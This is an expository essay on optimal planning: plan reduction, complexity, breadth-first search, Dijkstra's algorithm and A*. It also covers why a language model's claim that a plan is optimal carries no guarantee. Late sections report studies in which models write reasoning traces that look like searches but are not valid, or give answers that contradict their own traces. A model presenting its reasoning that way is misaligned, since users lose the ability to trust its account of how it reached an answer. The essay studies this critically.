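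Large differences in cost have the same effect. Suppose the original actions cost 1 each and the added action costs 2ⁿ, where n is the number of facts. A shortest plan has fewer than 2ⁿ actions, so the added action is again optimal only if the original task has no plan. Small whole-number costs don't have this effect, because we can replace an action of cost 3 with a chain of three actions of cost 1. Aghighi and Bäckström connect their results with a problem that planning researchers had already seen in practice, that free actions can lead to very long plans with very low costs.

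### Deleting unnecessary actions

A more modest way to improve a plan, and often a worthwhile one, is to delete the actions it doesn't need. Salerno, Fuentetaja and Seipp report in *Finding Minimal Plan Reductions Using Classical Planning* (2025) that half the actions in one fast planner's plans for a data-network domain were redundant, and 55% in another planner's plans for a hiking domain. But finding the best set of deletions is hard.

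The simplest method tries deleting each action on its own. It misses actions that are redundant only as a group, such as the last two in a Blocksworld plan from Bohnet and colleagues, which lifted a block and put it back. Deleting only the lift leaves no block in hand to put down, and deleting only the final action leaves the block in the air, but the plan still works if both are deleted.

In *A Spectrum of Plan Justifications*, Fink and Yang (1993) call a plan well-justified if no single action can be removed without breaking the plan, and perfectly justified if no group of actions can be. A program can make a plan well-justified in polynomial time, but they prove that making it perfectly justified is NP-hard. A plan of 63 actions has 2⁶³ possible selections of actions to keep, which is too many to try.

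They also describe a fast approximate method. It deletes one action, then every action that this makes impossible, and keeps the shorter plan if it still reaches the goal. In the Blocksworld plan, deleting the lift makes the final action impossible, so the method deletes both.

This method can still miss the best deletions. Salerno and colleagues give an abstract example that we can picture as three lamps, all of them off at the start. The goal is to have all three on. The plan has five actions:

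1. Turn on lamps 1 and 2 together with a shared switch.
2. Turn both off again.
3. Turn on lamp 1.
4. Turn on lamp 3.
5. Turn on lamp 2.

Keeping only actions 1 and 4 lights all three lamps. Deleting the first two actions instead, because they cancel out, leaves a three-action plan from which nothing more can be removed. To find the best deletions reliably, Salerno and colleagues rewrite the problem as a new planning task and run an optimal planner on it. The optimal solution to this task is the lowest-cost selection of the original actions that still reaches the goal.

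Even the best deletions may leave a plan far from optimal. None of the 255 ways to delete one or more actions from the eight-action jug plan leaves a valid plan, so the plan is perfectly justified, but it is still two actions longer than necessary. Deletion can only remove actions and keep the rest in order, so it cannot produce the six-action plan, which begins by filling the large jug, an action that the eight-action plan never includes.

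### Where the comparison holds

The claim that checking is as hard as finding applies to the worst cases in a family of problems as the inputs grow, not to any particular puzzle. The jugs have at most 6 × 4 = 24 whole-litre states, and a computer can examine them all in an instant. Large tasks can be manageable too. Bäckström and Jonsson point out that most standard test problems for planners are NP-complete or easier, not PSPACE-complete, and that many planners handle them well.

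Worst-case hardness also does not rule out guarantees in particular domains. In *LeanPlan* (2026), coding agents based on a language model wrote search heuristics for thirteen planning domains, with machine-checked proofs that the heuristics preserve optimality. The resulting planner solved more tasks overall than Scorpion, a leading optimal planner.

For some problems, finding an optimal solution and checking one are both easy. If the input is a road map that lists every junction and road, a computer can find a shortest route in polynomial time, and can check another route by comparing lengths. Linear programs, in which the constraints and the quantity to optimise are linear, can also be solved in polynomial time, as can matching problems such as the dating agency's. Planning also amounts to finding a shortest or cheapest path, but the network of states can be exponentially larger than the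 description in the input.

Checking that a plan is optimal can be easy even when it has a huge number of alternatives. In an example from Papadimitriou and Steiglitz, a machine is free for 20 hours and can run either one large job that takes all 20 or any 20 of 40 small jobs that take an hour each. Every job has a reward. There are more than 137 billion ways to choose the 20 small jobs. But to check that the large job is the best choice, we only need to add up the 20 highest rewards among the small jobs and compare the total with the large job's reward.

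Conversely, optimisation can be hard in tasks that look simple. Bylander considers tasks in which actions have no preconditions and each makes at most three facts true. The order of actions then doesn't matter, and any solvable task has an obvious plan, which is to carry out every action once. Deciding whether k actions are enough is still NP-complete, because it means determining whether any set of at most k actions achieves all the goals.

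Finding an optimal plan can be much harder than finding a valid one. In Blocksworld, putting every block on the table and then building the required stacks from the bottom up always gives a valid plan quickly, but finding a shortest plan is NP-hard. The difference can be even larger. *Limitations of Acyclic Causal Graphs for Planning* (Jonsson, Jonsson and Lööw, 2013) describes a class of tasks in which deciding whether a plan exists is in P, but deciding whether one exists within a given length is PSPACE-complete. A language model's success at producing valid plans is therefore weak evidence that it can judge whether a plan is optimal.

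These limits apply to every program, including search programs. *Constraint-aware Path Planning from Natural Language Instructions Using Large Language Models* (2026) mentions NP-hardness when it explains why routes written by language models carry no performance guarantee. The routing problems it studies are NP-hard for conventional solvers too, yet some of those solvers guarantee optimal routes. NP-hardness also doesn't explain the models' invalid answers. Most of the models tested struggled once a problem had more than 15 to 20 cities, and sometimes left cities out or visited them twice. A simple program can avoid both errors by going through the list of cities once.

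Unless P = NP, no method can find optimal plans both reliably and in polynomial time, even when the plans are short. A search program with an optimality guarantee is reliable but takes exponential time or memory on some tasks. If it runs out of time or memory before ruling out every better plan, it stops and the user knows that no plan has been proved optimal.

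## What breadth-first search guarantees, and on what conditions

Breadth-first search (BFS) examines states in order of their distance from the start, which is the smallest number of actions needed to reach them. By the time it reaches a goal, it has already checked every closer state and found that none is a goal. BFS needs no insight into the problem to do this. Moore wrote that his methods for finding the shortest path through a maze "require no foresight or ingenuity, and hence deserve to be called algorithms" (quoted in the University of Illinois' *Shortest Paths*).

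### How the search works

The program keeps a queue of states that it has reached but not yet explored from, and a set of all the states it has visited. For each visited state it also keeps a parent link, which records the previous state and the action that led from there. If the start is not already a goal, the program works as follows:

1. Put the start state in the queue and in the visited set.
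2. Take the state that has been in the queue longest. If the queue is empty, stop and report that no plan exists.
3. Expand this state, which means listing every state that one action can reach from it. The code that produces the list is the successor function.
4. Add each successor that is not yet in the visited set to that set and to the back of the queue, and record its parent link. If it is a goal state, stop and follow the parent links back to the start to read off the plan.
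5. Go back to step 2.

In the version in the University of Toronto's *CSCB63 Tutorial 6*, the program also stores each state's depth, which is one more than its parent's. The states at one depth form a layer. These are the layers for the jug puzzle:

| Depth | New states | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 1 |
| 1 | (5, 0), (0, 3) | 2 |
| 2 | (5, 3), (2, 3), (3, 0) | 3 |
| 3 | (2, 0), (3, 3) | 2 |
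| 4 | (0, 2), (5, 1) | 2 |
| 5 | (5, 2), (0, 1) | 2 |
| 6 | (4, 3), a goal | search stops |

None of the 12 states at depths 0 to 5 has 4 litres in the larger jug, so no plan has five actions or fewer. The parent links from (4, 3) lead back through (5, 2), (0, 2), (2, 0), (2, 3) and (5, 0), which gives the six-action plan.

The program applies only 34 actions to fill the table to depth 5, although there are 9,330 sequences of one to five actions. Many of those sequences are impossible, and the others keep returning to the same few states. For example, filling both jugs in either order leads to (5, 3), and the search explores from (5, 3) only once. The table is short enough to check by hand, so it could serve as a certificate if it also listed each state's successors.

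By contrast, the program in Programming Praxis' *Water Jugs Puzzle* (2016) tries only two routines. One keeps filling the small jug and pouring it into the large one, and the other does the reverse. The program returns the smaller number of steps. It also gives 6, which is correct, but running it does not rule out a shorter plan that follows neither routine. Ruling that out takes a separate mathematical argument.

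### Why the first goal is a nearest one

Florida State University's *Breadth-First Search* uses induction on layers to prove that BFS finds a shortest plan. Layer k contains the states at distance k from the start. The induction shows that BFS adds every state in layer k to the queue before any state that is farther away.

This is true of layer 0, which contains only the start. Suppose it is true up to layer k, and let t be any state in layer k + 1. A shortest route to t reaches it from some state s in layer k. When the program expands s, the successor function lists t. If t is not in the visited set, the program adds it to the queue. If t is already in the visited set, the program must have added it while expanding another state in layer k, because no state in an earlier layer can lead to t in one action. So once the program has expanded all of layer k, all of layer k + 1 is in the queue.

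While the program expands layer k, it adds only states in layer k + 1. Each of these states is within k + 1 actions of the start, and it cannot belong to layers 0 to k, because those states are already in the visited set. The program takes the oldest states first, so it finishes each layer before it starts the next.

Suppose the first goal state appears at depth d. The program has already tested every state in layers 0 to d − 1 and found no goal, so every valid plan has at least d actions. The plan from the parent links has exactly d actions, so it is a shortest plan.

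### What the proof assumes

The argument relies on five conditions, and the jug puzzle shows what happens when each one fails.

- **The successor function omits nothing.** The proof needs this where expanding s has to list t. If the programmer forgets the action "pour large into small", the search never gets from (5, 0) to (2, 3), and it returns the eight-action plan.
- **The goal test recognises every goal state.** Otherwise an earlier layer may contain a goal that the program missed. If the test also requires the small jug to be empty, the search passes over (4, 3) and returns a seven-action plan that ends by emptying the small jug for no reason.
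- **All actions cost the same.** Layers count actions, so the nearest goal is the cheapest only if costs are equal. If we count water instead, the eight-action plan is the cheaper one.
- **The program never mistakes a new state for one it has visited.** Suppose it identifies states by the total amount of water. It then takes (2, 3) for (5, 0) and (3, 0) for (0, 3), runs out of states after finding four, and reports that no plan exists.
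- **Nothing cuts the search short.** The proof needs the program to expand every state in a layer, not only the promising ones.

Errors of omission are the dangerous ones, because when the successor function or the goal test leaves something out, the plan still passes the validator VAL but may be too long. If the successor function instead lists some impossible moves, the search covers every real plan along with some invalid ones, and returns the shortest of them all. If that plan passes VAL, it is optimal, because no real plan is shorter. If it fails, the user finds out. A goal test that accepts too much is harmless for the same reason.

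Unlike mistaking a new state for a duplicate, missing a duplicate only uses extra time and memory, as long as the program eventually catches it. "Eager vs. Lazy Duplicate Detection in A*" (Suzuki and Fukunaga, 2026) describes search programs that deliberately let duplicates into the queue and discard them when they come out.

### When the search runs out of states

BFS can also prove that a task has no plan. Suppose the goal is to have exactly 1 litre in each jug. The search reaches (4, 3) and (1, 0) at depth 6 and (4, 0) and (1, 3) at depth 7, then finds no new states. Its queue is empty after 16 states, none of which is (1, 1).

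As with depth-first search that records visited states, no action now leads out of the visited set, so no plan of any length reaches (1, 1). Behnke, Kilian and Gattinger (2026) proved this property for several search algorithms in *A∗ with hmax Definitely Finds Optimal Plans*, using Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

In a University of Illinois exercise with three jars, students have to find an algorithm that either gives the smallest number of operations needed to reach a target amount or correctly reports that the amount is impossible. The model answer is breadth-first search. The number of reachable states has to be finite, because if there are infinitely many and none is a goal, the queue never empties and the search never stops.

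### Unequal costs and Dijkstra's algorithm

BFS can handle actions with different costs if we break each one into a chain of unit-cost actions, but it then spends most of its time inside the chains. In an example from the teaching site Rosalind, the road from S to A takes 100 minutes, the road from S to B takes 200, and the road from A to B takes 50. A BFS that starts at S and advances minute by minute reaches neither A nor B in the first 99 minutes. It would be easier to set an alarm for each expected arrival, at 100 minutes for A and 200 for B, and sleep until one rings. When A's alarm rings, we move B's alarm to 150 minutes, because B is only 50 minutes from A.

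For each state s it has reached, Dijkstra's algorithm stores g(s), the lowest cost of any route to s found so far. It always expands the state with the smallest g on the open list, which holds the states it has reached but not yet expanded. Whenever it finds a lower-cost route to a state, it updates that state's g and parent link.

The program must not stop until it selects a goal state for expansion, even if a goal has already appeared. B first appears when the program expands S, with a travel time of 200 minutes. If the program stopped there, it would return the direct road and miss the 150-minute route.

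Waiting is enough if no action has a negative cost. When the program selects a state t, any other route to t that it has not yet followed to the end must pass through a state still on the open list. Reaching that state costs at least g(t), because the program selected the state with the lowest cost, and the rest of the route cannot reduce the total. Therefore, no route to t costs less than g(t).

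In the jug problem, suppose we weight each action by the litres of water it uses. Twelve states can be reached with 8 litres or less, and none of them has 4 litres in the large jug. The algorithm then reaches (4, 0) with 9 litres, so the eight-action plan uses the least water possible. BFS would have returned a plan that uses 10 litres.

### Guided search and A*

Dijkstra's algorithm explores in every direction, including away from the goal. *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths* (Hart, Nilsson and Raphael, 1968) described A*, which adds a heuristic h(s), an estimate of the remaining cost from state s to the goal. A* expands the state on the open list with the smallest f(s) = g(s) + h(s), where g(s) is the cost so far. Like Dijkstra's algorithm, it stops when it selects a goal. If h is zero everywhere, the two algorithms are the same, and Behnke and colleagues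 use the same code for both.

A heuristic is admissible if it never overestimates the remaining cost. For road routes, Hart and colleagues suggest the straight-line distance to the destination, since no road can be shorter. In a sliding-tile puzzle, we can add up how many squares each tile is from its goal position, because every move shifts one tile by one square.

A* returns an optimal plan if its heuristic is admissible.

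1. Follow the states of the optimal plan from the start for as long as A* has already expanded them by a cheapest route. Call the next state n.
2. When A* expanded the state just before n, it found a cheapest route to n. So g(n) is correct, and n is on the open list.
3. The estimate h(n) is at most the true remaining cost, so f(n) = g(n) + h(n) is at most C.
4. If A* were about to stop at a goal that it had reached at a cost above C, the f-value of that goal would also be above C. A* would have selected n instead.

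A* therefore cannot stop at a goal that costs more than C. Step 1 assumes that the optimal plan always has a state left that A* has not yet expanded by a cheapest route. Hart and colleagues took something similar for granted, and Behnke and colleagues had to prove it separately before Lean would accept the argument. (Aristotle, a language model trained to write Lean proofs, proved the main lemma for them.)

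The three roads show why the proof fails when the heuristic overestimates. Let B be the destination, and suppose the heuristic estimates 120 minutes for the 50-minute road from A to B. After A* expands S, f(A) = 100 + 120 = 220 and f(B) = 200 + 0 = 200. A* selects B and returns the 200-minute road without expanding A. With an estimate of 90, which is also too high, f(A) would be 190, and A* would expand A and find the 150-minute route. An inadmissible heuristic can therefore produce optimal plans in many tests. Some planners accept overestimates to save time. Weighted A*, for example, multiplies the heuristic by a constant.

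Admissibility is hard to confirm directly because it concerns every plan from every state. *LeanPlan* uses two conditions that are easier to prove. The heuristic must be zero at every goal, and it must be consistent, meaning that h(s) ≤ c + h(s′) whenever an action of cost c leads from s to s′. Each action can then lower the estimate by at most its own cost. A plan from s₀ with costs c₁, …, cₙ ends at a goal, where the estimate is zero, so h(s₀) is at most c₁ + … + cₙ. This holds for every plan from s₀, including the lowest-cost one, so the heuristic is admissible.

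Consistency also ensures that A* has found an optimal route to a state by the time it first expands that state. With a heuristic that is admissible but not consistent, A* can expand a state too early. If it later finds a better route to that state, it has to reopen the state by putting it back on the open list. Suppose the destination is now T, 100 minutes beyond B, and let h(A) = 140 and h(B) = 0. Both estimates are below the true values of 150 and 100. A* expands B first, since f(B) = 200 and f(A) = 240, and finds a 300-minute route to T. It then expands A and finds that B is only 150 minutes from the start. If it reopens B, it finds the optimal 250-minute route. Without reopening, A* returns the 300-minute route, even though the heuristic is admissible.

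Some newer planners update their heuristics during the search as they learn more about the task. *A Formalism for Optimal Search with Dynamic Heuristics (Extended Version)* (Christen, Pommerening and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers have often cited the classic A* results for these planners, although those results do not automatically apply.

The guarantees can also fail when there are infinitely many states or when costs are negative. *Search Theory* (Stein, Lettmann and Hagen, 2021) includes an infinite path whose actions cost 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The total never reaches 1, so A* could follow the path forever and never select a goal that costs 1. Hart and colleagues exclude this case by requiring every cost to be at least some fixed positive amount. *Search Theory* also shows a loop with a negative total cost, which a route can repeat to lower its cost without limit. Classical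 planning has finitely many states, so neither problem arises there if no cost is negative.

Infinite searches are a practical concern in hierarchical planning, where the planner breaks large tasks into smaller ones. *How Good is Perfect* (Yousefi, Schmautz and colleagues, 2025) checked the domains from the latest competition for one form of this problem. In more than half of them, A* without a visited set could fail to find an existing plan even if its heuristic were always exactly right.

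### Time and memory

Suppose every state leads to three new ones. Layer 20 then contains 3²⁰ states, about 3.5 billion, and layers 0 to 20 together contain about 5.2 billion. A program that processes a million states a second needs nearly an hour and a half to search them all. Ten more layers multiply the work by 59,049, which increases the time to almost ten years. Memory may run out sooner, because the visited set has to hold every state. At 16 bytes each, 5.2 billion states take up about 84 gigabytes.

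The 15-puzzle, in which 15 numbered tiles slide around a 4 × 4 tray with one gap, has 16!/2 reachable positions, or about 10 trillion. *Large-Scale Parallel Breadth-First Search* (Korf and Schultze, 2005) describes the first complete breadth-first search of them. The search took 28 days and 8 hours and used up to 1.4 terabytes of disk space. The largest layer, at depth 53, had 784 billion positions. With the gap starting in a corner, the greatest distance to any position was 80 moves, and exactly 17 positions were that far away.

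They saved space by storing only the positions still to be expanded, and noting which moves led back to positions already expanded. Recognising duplicates saved far more. They estimated that a depth-first search with no record of visited positions would generate 2.5 × 10¹⁷ positions by depth 53, over 20,000 times the number of distinct positions.

Hardware faults can undermine such a long search. Several attempts failed because of disk errors, which are normally very rare but occurred almost every week at this volume of data. Korf and Schultze switched to a set of disks that could reconstruct lost data. The completed search found exactly 16!/2 positions, which increased their confidence that it was correct.

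A good heuristic reduces the work, often greatly, but large tasks can still be too hard to solve. Given up to five minutes per task, LeanPlan solved 162 of 1,170 test tasks with no guidance beyond recognising goal states, and 348 with its model-written heuristics.

### What an unfinished search proves

If BFS runs out of time, the layers it completed still establish a lower bound on plan length. Suppose it has finished layers 0 to 20 without finding a goal. Every plan then has at least 21 actions, but the search has not shown that a 21-action plan, or any plan, exists.

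This lower bound can be useful if a plan is available from another source. Suppose a language model supplies a plan with 24 actions and VAL accepts it. The optimum is between 21 and 24, so the plan is at most three actions too long. Its optimality gap, measured from the lower bound, is 3/21, or about 14%. If the model's plan had 21 actions, the unfinished search would prove it optimal without having found any plan.

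A* also provides a lower bound on the optimal cost when it stops early, if its heuristic is admissible. By the proof above, some state on the open list always has an f-value no greater than the optimal cost, so the smallest f-value on the list is a lower bound.

### How a program can lose the guarantee unnoticed

Programmers often limit a search to save time. Beam search keeps only a fixed number of states from each layer, usually those that look most promising. In Tree of Thoughts, a language model proposes and scores the steps of a search. Katz and colleagues point out that this method limits the beam, the depth and the number of successors per state. Its version of BFS is therefore incomplete.

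Suppose we search the jug puzzle with a beam of two and prefer states in which the amount in the large jug is closest to 4 litres. At depth 2 the program keeps (5, 3) and (3, 0), each 1 litre away, and discards (2, 3), 2 litres away. The six-action plan goes through (2, 3), so the program returns the eight-action plan instead. With a beam of three it would discard nothing, since no layer has more than three states, and the guarantee would hold.

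Any plan that BFS finds within a depth limit is still optimal, because the search has completed all the earlier layers. But with a limit of five actions, BFS finds no plan for the jug task, and a program that then reports the task as unsolvable is wrong. LeanPlan, which ignores plans above a very high cost limit, reports in such cases only that it found no plan.

The table shows how to test for these faults and some of the earlier ones.

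| Fault | What the program returns | Test that can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Beam limit | A valid plan that may be too long, or no plan | Record whether the program ever discards a state, or rerun it with a wider beam |
| Depth limit | "No plan" for some solvable tasks | Run it on tasks whose known shortest plans exceed the limit |
| Missing action | A valid plan that may be too long, or no plan | Take valid plans from another source and check that the successor function lists every step |
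| Stopping at the first goal generated, with unequal costs | A valid plan that may cost too much | Compare costs with Dijkstra's algorithm on small tasks with unequal costs |
| Overestimating heuristic | A valid plan that may cost too much | On small tasks, compare the estimate with the true remaining cost from every state |

VAL accepts every plan these faulty programs return, as long as the actions they use are correct. Tests with equal action costs may never reveal a program that stops too early, because BFS can then correctly stop at the first goal it generates.

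Counting states can miss a fault too. If a complete search of the jugs omits the action "pour large into small", it still reaches all 16 states, but by longer routes. Comparing the number of states at each depth would expose the error, because depth 2 has two states instead of three. Replaying the six-action plan would also expose it, because the plan's second step is the missing action.

Under the International Planning Competition's *Evaluation schema* for 2008, a planner that returned even one non-optimal plan scored zero for the whole domain, although the organisers would try to let its developers fix the bug and run the planner again. To detect such plans, the organisers planned to find optimal solutions themselves, mainly with domain-specific solvers. In its 2023 learning track, the competition disqualified an optimal planner if it returned non-optimal plans in more than one domain.

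Comparing planners is a good way to find errors, since if two return plans of different cost for the same task, at least one plan is not optimal. In the tests of LeanPlan, all the planners that solved a task found plans of the same cost. But planners that read the same faulty PDDL file can all return the same wrong answer. Katz and colleagues note that a set of test problems may miss corner cases in the successor function or goal test, even when the score on it is perfect.

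A proof about the program covers the cases that tests miss. Behnke and colleagues proved their planner correct in Lean, but they wrote it for ease of proof, and it can handle only about 10 to 20 yes-or-no facts. One task with 14 facts took it over 18 minutes. LeanPlan, whose search also has a machine-checked proof, is much faster. On the competition tasks that LeanPlan and Scorpion, a planner with no such proof, both solved without a guiding heuristic, LeanPlan's search took about 1.5 times as long as Scorpion's. Neither proof covers the program that reads the PDDL files, so an error there could still make the planner solve the wrong task.

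## Why a language model's answer does not carry that guarantee

Breadth-first search stops only when it has reached a goal after testing every closer state, or when it has no states left to expand. Stopping is therefore evidence that the plan it returns is a shortest one or, if it returns none, that no plan exists. A correct BFS cannot return the six-action jug plan before it has tested all 12 states within five actions of the start.

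A language model's reply ends when the system picks a token that marks the end of the text, or when the text reaches a length limit. The probability of the end token depends on the text so far, and no rule keeps it at zero until the model has ruled out every shorter plan. The reply ends the same way whether the model has compared a hundred plans or considered only one, so its end doesn't show that the model ruled out any plan.

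A language model generates the sentence "this is the shortest plan" one token at a time, just as it generates the plan, and can do so without having compared any alternatives. The sentence would be useful evidence if the model wrote it mostly when it was true, but somebody would have to measure that, using another method to find the shortest plans.

A language model asked for a shortest plan may not return one. In *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles*, Cheng and Ling (2026) asked seven models for shortest solutions to sliding-tile puzzles on a 4 × 4 board, without tools. The three strongest, OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 5.5, each solved the puzzle in all 960 attempts, but at most 27% of any model's solutions were as short as possible.

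### Keeping the shortest of many samples

A user can ask for many plans, check each one with VAL and keep the shortest that passes. This may well produce a better plan, but the length of a valid plan is only an upper bound on the optimal length. Proving optimality also requires a lower bound, which sampling more plans cannot provide.

If each sample has probability p of being an optimal plan, then N independent samples include at least one optimal plan with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. When p is 1%, this probability is 63% for 100 samples and 95% for 300. But the user doesn't know p, which differs between problems and may be close to zero. In Cheng and Ling's main test, GPT-5.6 Sol reached the goal in 802 of 960 attempts, but never by a shortest route. It had three attempts at each of 320 boards, so keeping the best of the three would not have given an optimal plan for any board.

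In theory, a model that gives every token at least some probability will eventually produce every possible plan if sampled repeatedly. But sampling, unlike BFS, does not show when all the shorter plans have been covered.

### Agreement among samples and among models

Another common method is to ask the same question several times and take the most frequent answer. The idea is that answers vary when a model's confidence is low, so agreement suggests that an answer is right. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested this on 265,000 answers, in batches of 50 per question. On graduate-level science questions, at least 80% of the answers from GPT-4.1, an older model, agreed in 77% of the batches. The majority answer was wrong in 48% of those batches.

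Reasoning can make a model's errors more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two open-weight models with their reasoning mode on and off. On a set of maths problems, two wrong answers from the smaller model to the same problem matched 38% of the time without reasoning and 51% with it. The rate rose with reasoning in all ten comparisons. Wrong answers also became rarer, and the two effects on the accuracy gained by voting roughly cancelled out.

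Asking several models doesn't remove the problem, because their errors overlap too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the overlap is larger among accurate models and among models from the same developer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

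These studies used exam-style questions. Voting is even less suitable for finding optimal plans, because one shorter valid plan disproves any number of claims that a longer plan is optimal. If nine models return the eight-action jug plan and one returns the six-action plan, a vote selects the eight-action plan. Taking the shortest plan that VAL accepts selects the six-action plan, but doesn't show that six is the minimum.

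### How long a written proof would be

The reasoning text that a model writes before its answer, often called a trace, could prove that a plan is optimal, but only if it ruled out every better plan and someone checked it. A list of 12 states and their successors is enough for the jug puzzle, but such proofs soon become very long as puzzles get larger.

The 8-puzzle has eight numbered tiles and one gap on a 3 × 3 board. From the solved board, a player can reach 181,440 positions, and the hardest are 31 moves away. Writing down a position takes nine digits and a note of the position it came from, or about 20 tokens. Since every move can be undone, a search can start from the solved board and work outwards:

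| Positions within | Number of positions | Tokens, at 20 each |
|---|---|---|
| 13 moves of the solved board | 2,874 | 57,480 |
| 19 moves | 37,809 | 756,180 |
| 31 moves (all positions) | 181,440 | 3,628,800 |

Proving by BFS that a 20-move solution is optimal takes about 756,000 tokens (second row). A 64,000-token trace would cover only the first row, less than 2% of the positions.

A good lower bound on the solution length can make the proof much shorter. One such bound is the heuristic mentioned earlier, the total distance of the tiles from their goal squares. Cheng and Ling chose boards that have a solution of exactly this length. A model that found such a solution could have proved it optimal by adding up at most 15 distances. Most of the solutions the models returned were longer than this sum, so they were not optimal.

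### What models do when they search in text

In *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, Schepanowski and Ling (2025) gave fifty 8-puzzles, ten from each of five difficulty levels, to four models without tools: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 Thinking and GPT-5 mini. They allowed up to 64,000 tokens and 30 minutes per response, and told the models in the prompt that the solution did not have to be optimal.

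GPT-5-Thinking did best, solving 30% of the puzzles when its prompt included worked examples of a simple search method. Gemini solved one puzzle under one of the three prompts, and Llama solved none. Those two models failed mainly because they made impossible moves. Other attempts failed because the model stopped before reaching the goal or returned to an earlier position, which ended the attempt.

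Schepanowski and Ling then allowed up to three more attempts at each failed puzzle, starting from the last valid position. When given a description of its error and the optimal number of remaining moves, GPT-5-Thinking solved 68%. Its solutions averaged 49 moves, when 21 would have been enough.

In a final test, a program listed the legal moves and the model chose one at a time, up to a limit of 50. No model solved any puzzle, and GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier position every time. Schepanowski and Ling attribute this to weak planning, but the set-up probably contributed, because each request gave the current board, the legal moves and the previous move without listing the positions already visited. Depth-first search can also loop without such a list.

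The low success rates are out of date, since the strongest models in Cheng and Ling's study solved every puzzle on a larger board. But a model can solve every puzzle without ruling out shorter solutions.

In *From Pixels to BFS*, Rodríguez Salgado (2026) studied how models solve MazeBench, a set of 110 mazes shown as images. An answer counts only if it gives the shortest length and a shortest path, or correctly reports that the goal is unreachable. GPT-5.5 solved 96 of the 100 standard mazes at a medium reasoning setting and 15 with reasoning turned off. Rodríguez Salgado describes the models' method as "BFS in prose" because they turn the image into a text grid and then try out paths step by step.

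The comparison with BFS seems too generous. In one trace, Claude Opus 4.6 follows a path into a wall, tries others, finds one of 11 moves and one of 15, and keeps the shorter. BFS would list the cells in order of distance from the start and stop at the goal, without comparing complete paths. The model also misreads the 8 × 8 maze as 10 × 10.

GPT-5.5 solved only 4 of the 10 hardest mazes, which were 20 × 20, and twice reached its limit of 8,192 output tokens. At least 35% of the cells in these mazes were walls, so at most about 260 were open. Recording a BFS at 20 tokens per cell would take about 5,200 tokens. Reading the image takes some tokens too, but the limit seems to have been high enough for BFS, so the model was probably searching less efficiently than BFS would.

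GPT-5.5 also reported that four of these ten mazes had no path. That was true of three, but the fourth had a 41-step path, which a correct BFS would have found.

Small gaps in a search can go unnoticed for a long time. Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, found that earlier reasoning models skipped parts of the search space, revisited states and sometimes gave answers that contradicted their own traces. They model such a search as a tree of two-way choices with m solutions, each d choices deep. If q is the probability that the search keeps a branch it needs, its chance of finding at least one solution is

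1 − (1 − qᵈ⁻¹)ᵐ

With q = 0.95, d = 20 and ten solutions, the chance of finding at least one is 99%. If only one is optimal, the chance of finding it is 0.95¹⁹, or 38%. A search with gaps can therefore reliably find a valid plan but usually miss the optimal one.

A model trained on records of real searches may still write traces that look like searches but aren't. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models on mazes and records of A* searches, then checked every step of the traces the models wrote. They counted any valid path as correct, whether or not it was the shortest. On the mazes that needed the longest searches, only 52% of the correct answers came after a valid trace. In another experiment, further training that rewarded correct answers raised a model's score from 56% to 89%, while the share of its correct answers with valid traces fell from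 81% to 43%. A model trained on records from unrelated mazes scored 89% even without the further training.

Huang and colleagues had small open-weight models store the state of their search in separate files for states to explore, visited states, dead ends and candidate answers. Of the eight models that could use the files properly, seven were no more accurate overall than with ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

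### A track record and a guarantee

Suppose a model returns an optimal plan in each of 300 independent tests. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of a perfect record is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so the tests give a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate. In general, n tests without a failure give a bound of about 3/n. Showing that a model fails less than once in a million plans would take about three million tests without a failure.

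The bound applies only to problems drawn from the same distribution as the tests. GPT-5.5 scored 96 out of 100 on the standard set of mazes but 4 out of 10 on the hardest, which shows how much a change of distribution can matter. The tests also have to be independent. Cheng and Ling gave each model three attempts at each board, so 960 perfect attempts are closer to 320 independent tests. They note that observing no errors doesn't prove the error rate is zero.

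Counting how often a model's plans are not optimal also requires knowing the optimum for every test problem, so a track record can cover only problems that another method has already solved. Users with a harder problem must assume that the model does equally well on it, and they cannot test this directly.

Even a reliable bound on a model's failure rate doesn't show which answers are wrong. Someone who uses 1,000 plans from a model with a 1% failure rate should expect about ten of them not to be optimal, but can't tell from the rate which ten. The theorem about BFS, by contrast, applies to every problem that meets its conditions, however unusual.

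### Bugs, faithful traces and code tools

Search programs can have bugs too, so the answers of any program nobody has proved correct are also only probably optimal. But a theorem lists the conditions for BFS's guarantee, and anyone with the source code can check whether the program meets them. If a programmer finds a missing action and adds it, the correction applies to every later problem. Nobody has such a theorem for a language model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so there is no list of conditions to check.

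A certificate goes further because it lets users check the result without trusting the program. *The Refutation Gap* (2026) points out that programs often don't provide one, since their fastest mode produces no proof. In the AI-assisted system it studied, all 121 claims of optimality held up once the researchers required certificates.

A second objection is that a model could carry out BFS faithfully in its reasoning. Li, Song and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning*. They trained a small model to write out breadth-first and depth-first searches for puzzles about converting some resources into others. A program replayed every step, and both the search record and the plan were valid on 99.2% of 1,000 test problems.

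Across models of several sizes, 92% of first errors came at steps where the model had to record whether a state was new or already visited. Mistaking a new state for a visited one breaks a condition of the BFS proof. In 767 cases of such confusion, Li and colleagues had the models continue from just before the error, without help. Of these continuations, 87% ended in a valid plan but only 17% also had a valid search record, so checking only the plans would have missed most of the faulty searches.

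If a model writes a complete BFS trace and a correct checker accepts it, the checked trace has the guarantee. Anyone with the checker and the full trace can confirm this, but some models' reasoning is hidden. The checker that Li and colleagues used also works out every expected step, which amounts to repeating the search. Running BFS directly would give the same guarantee with less work.

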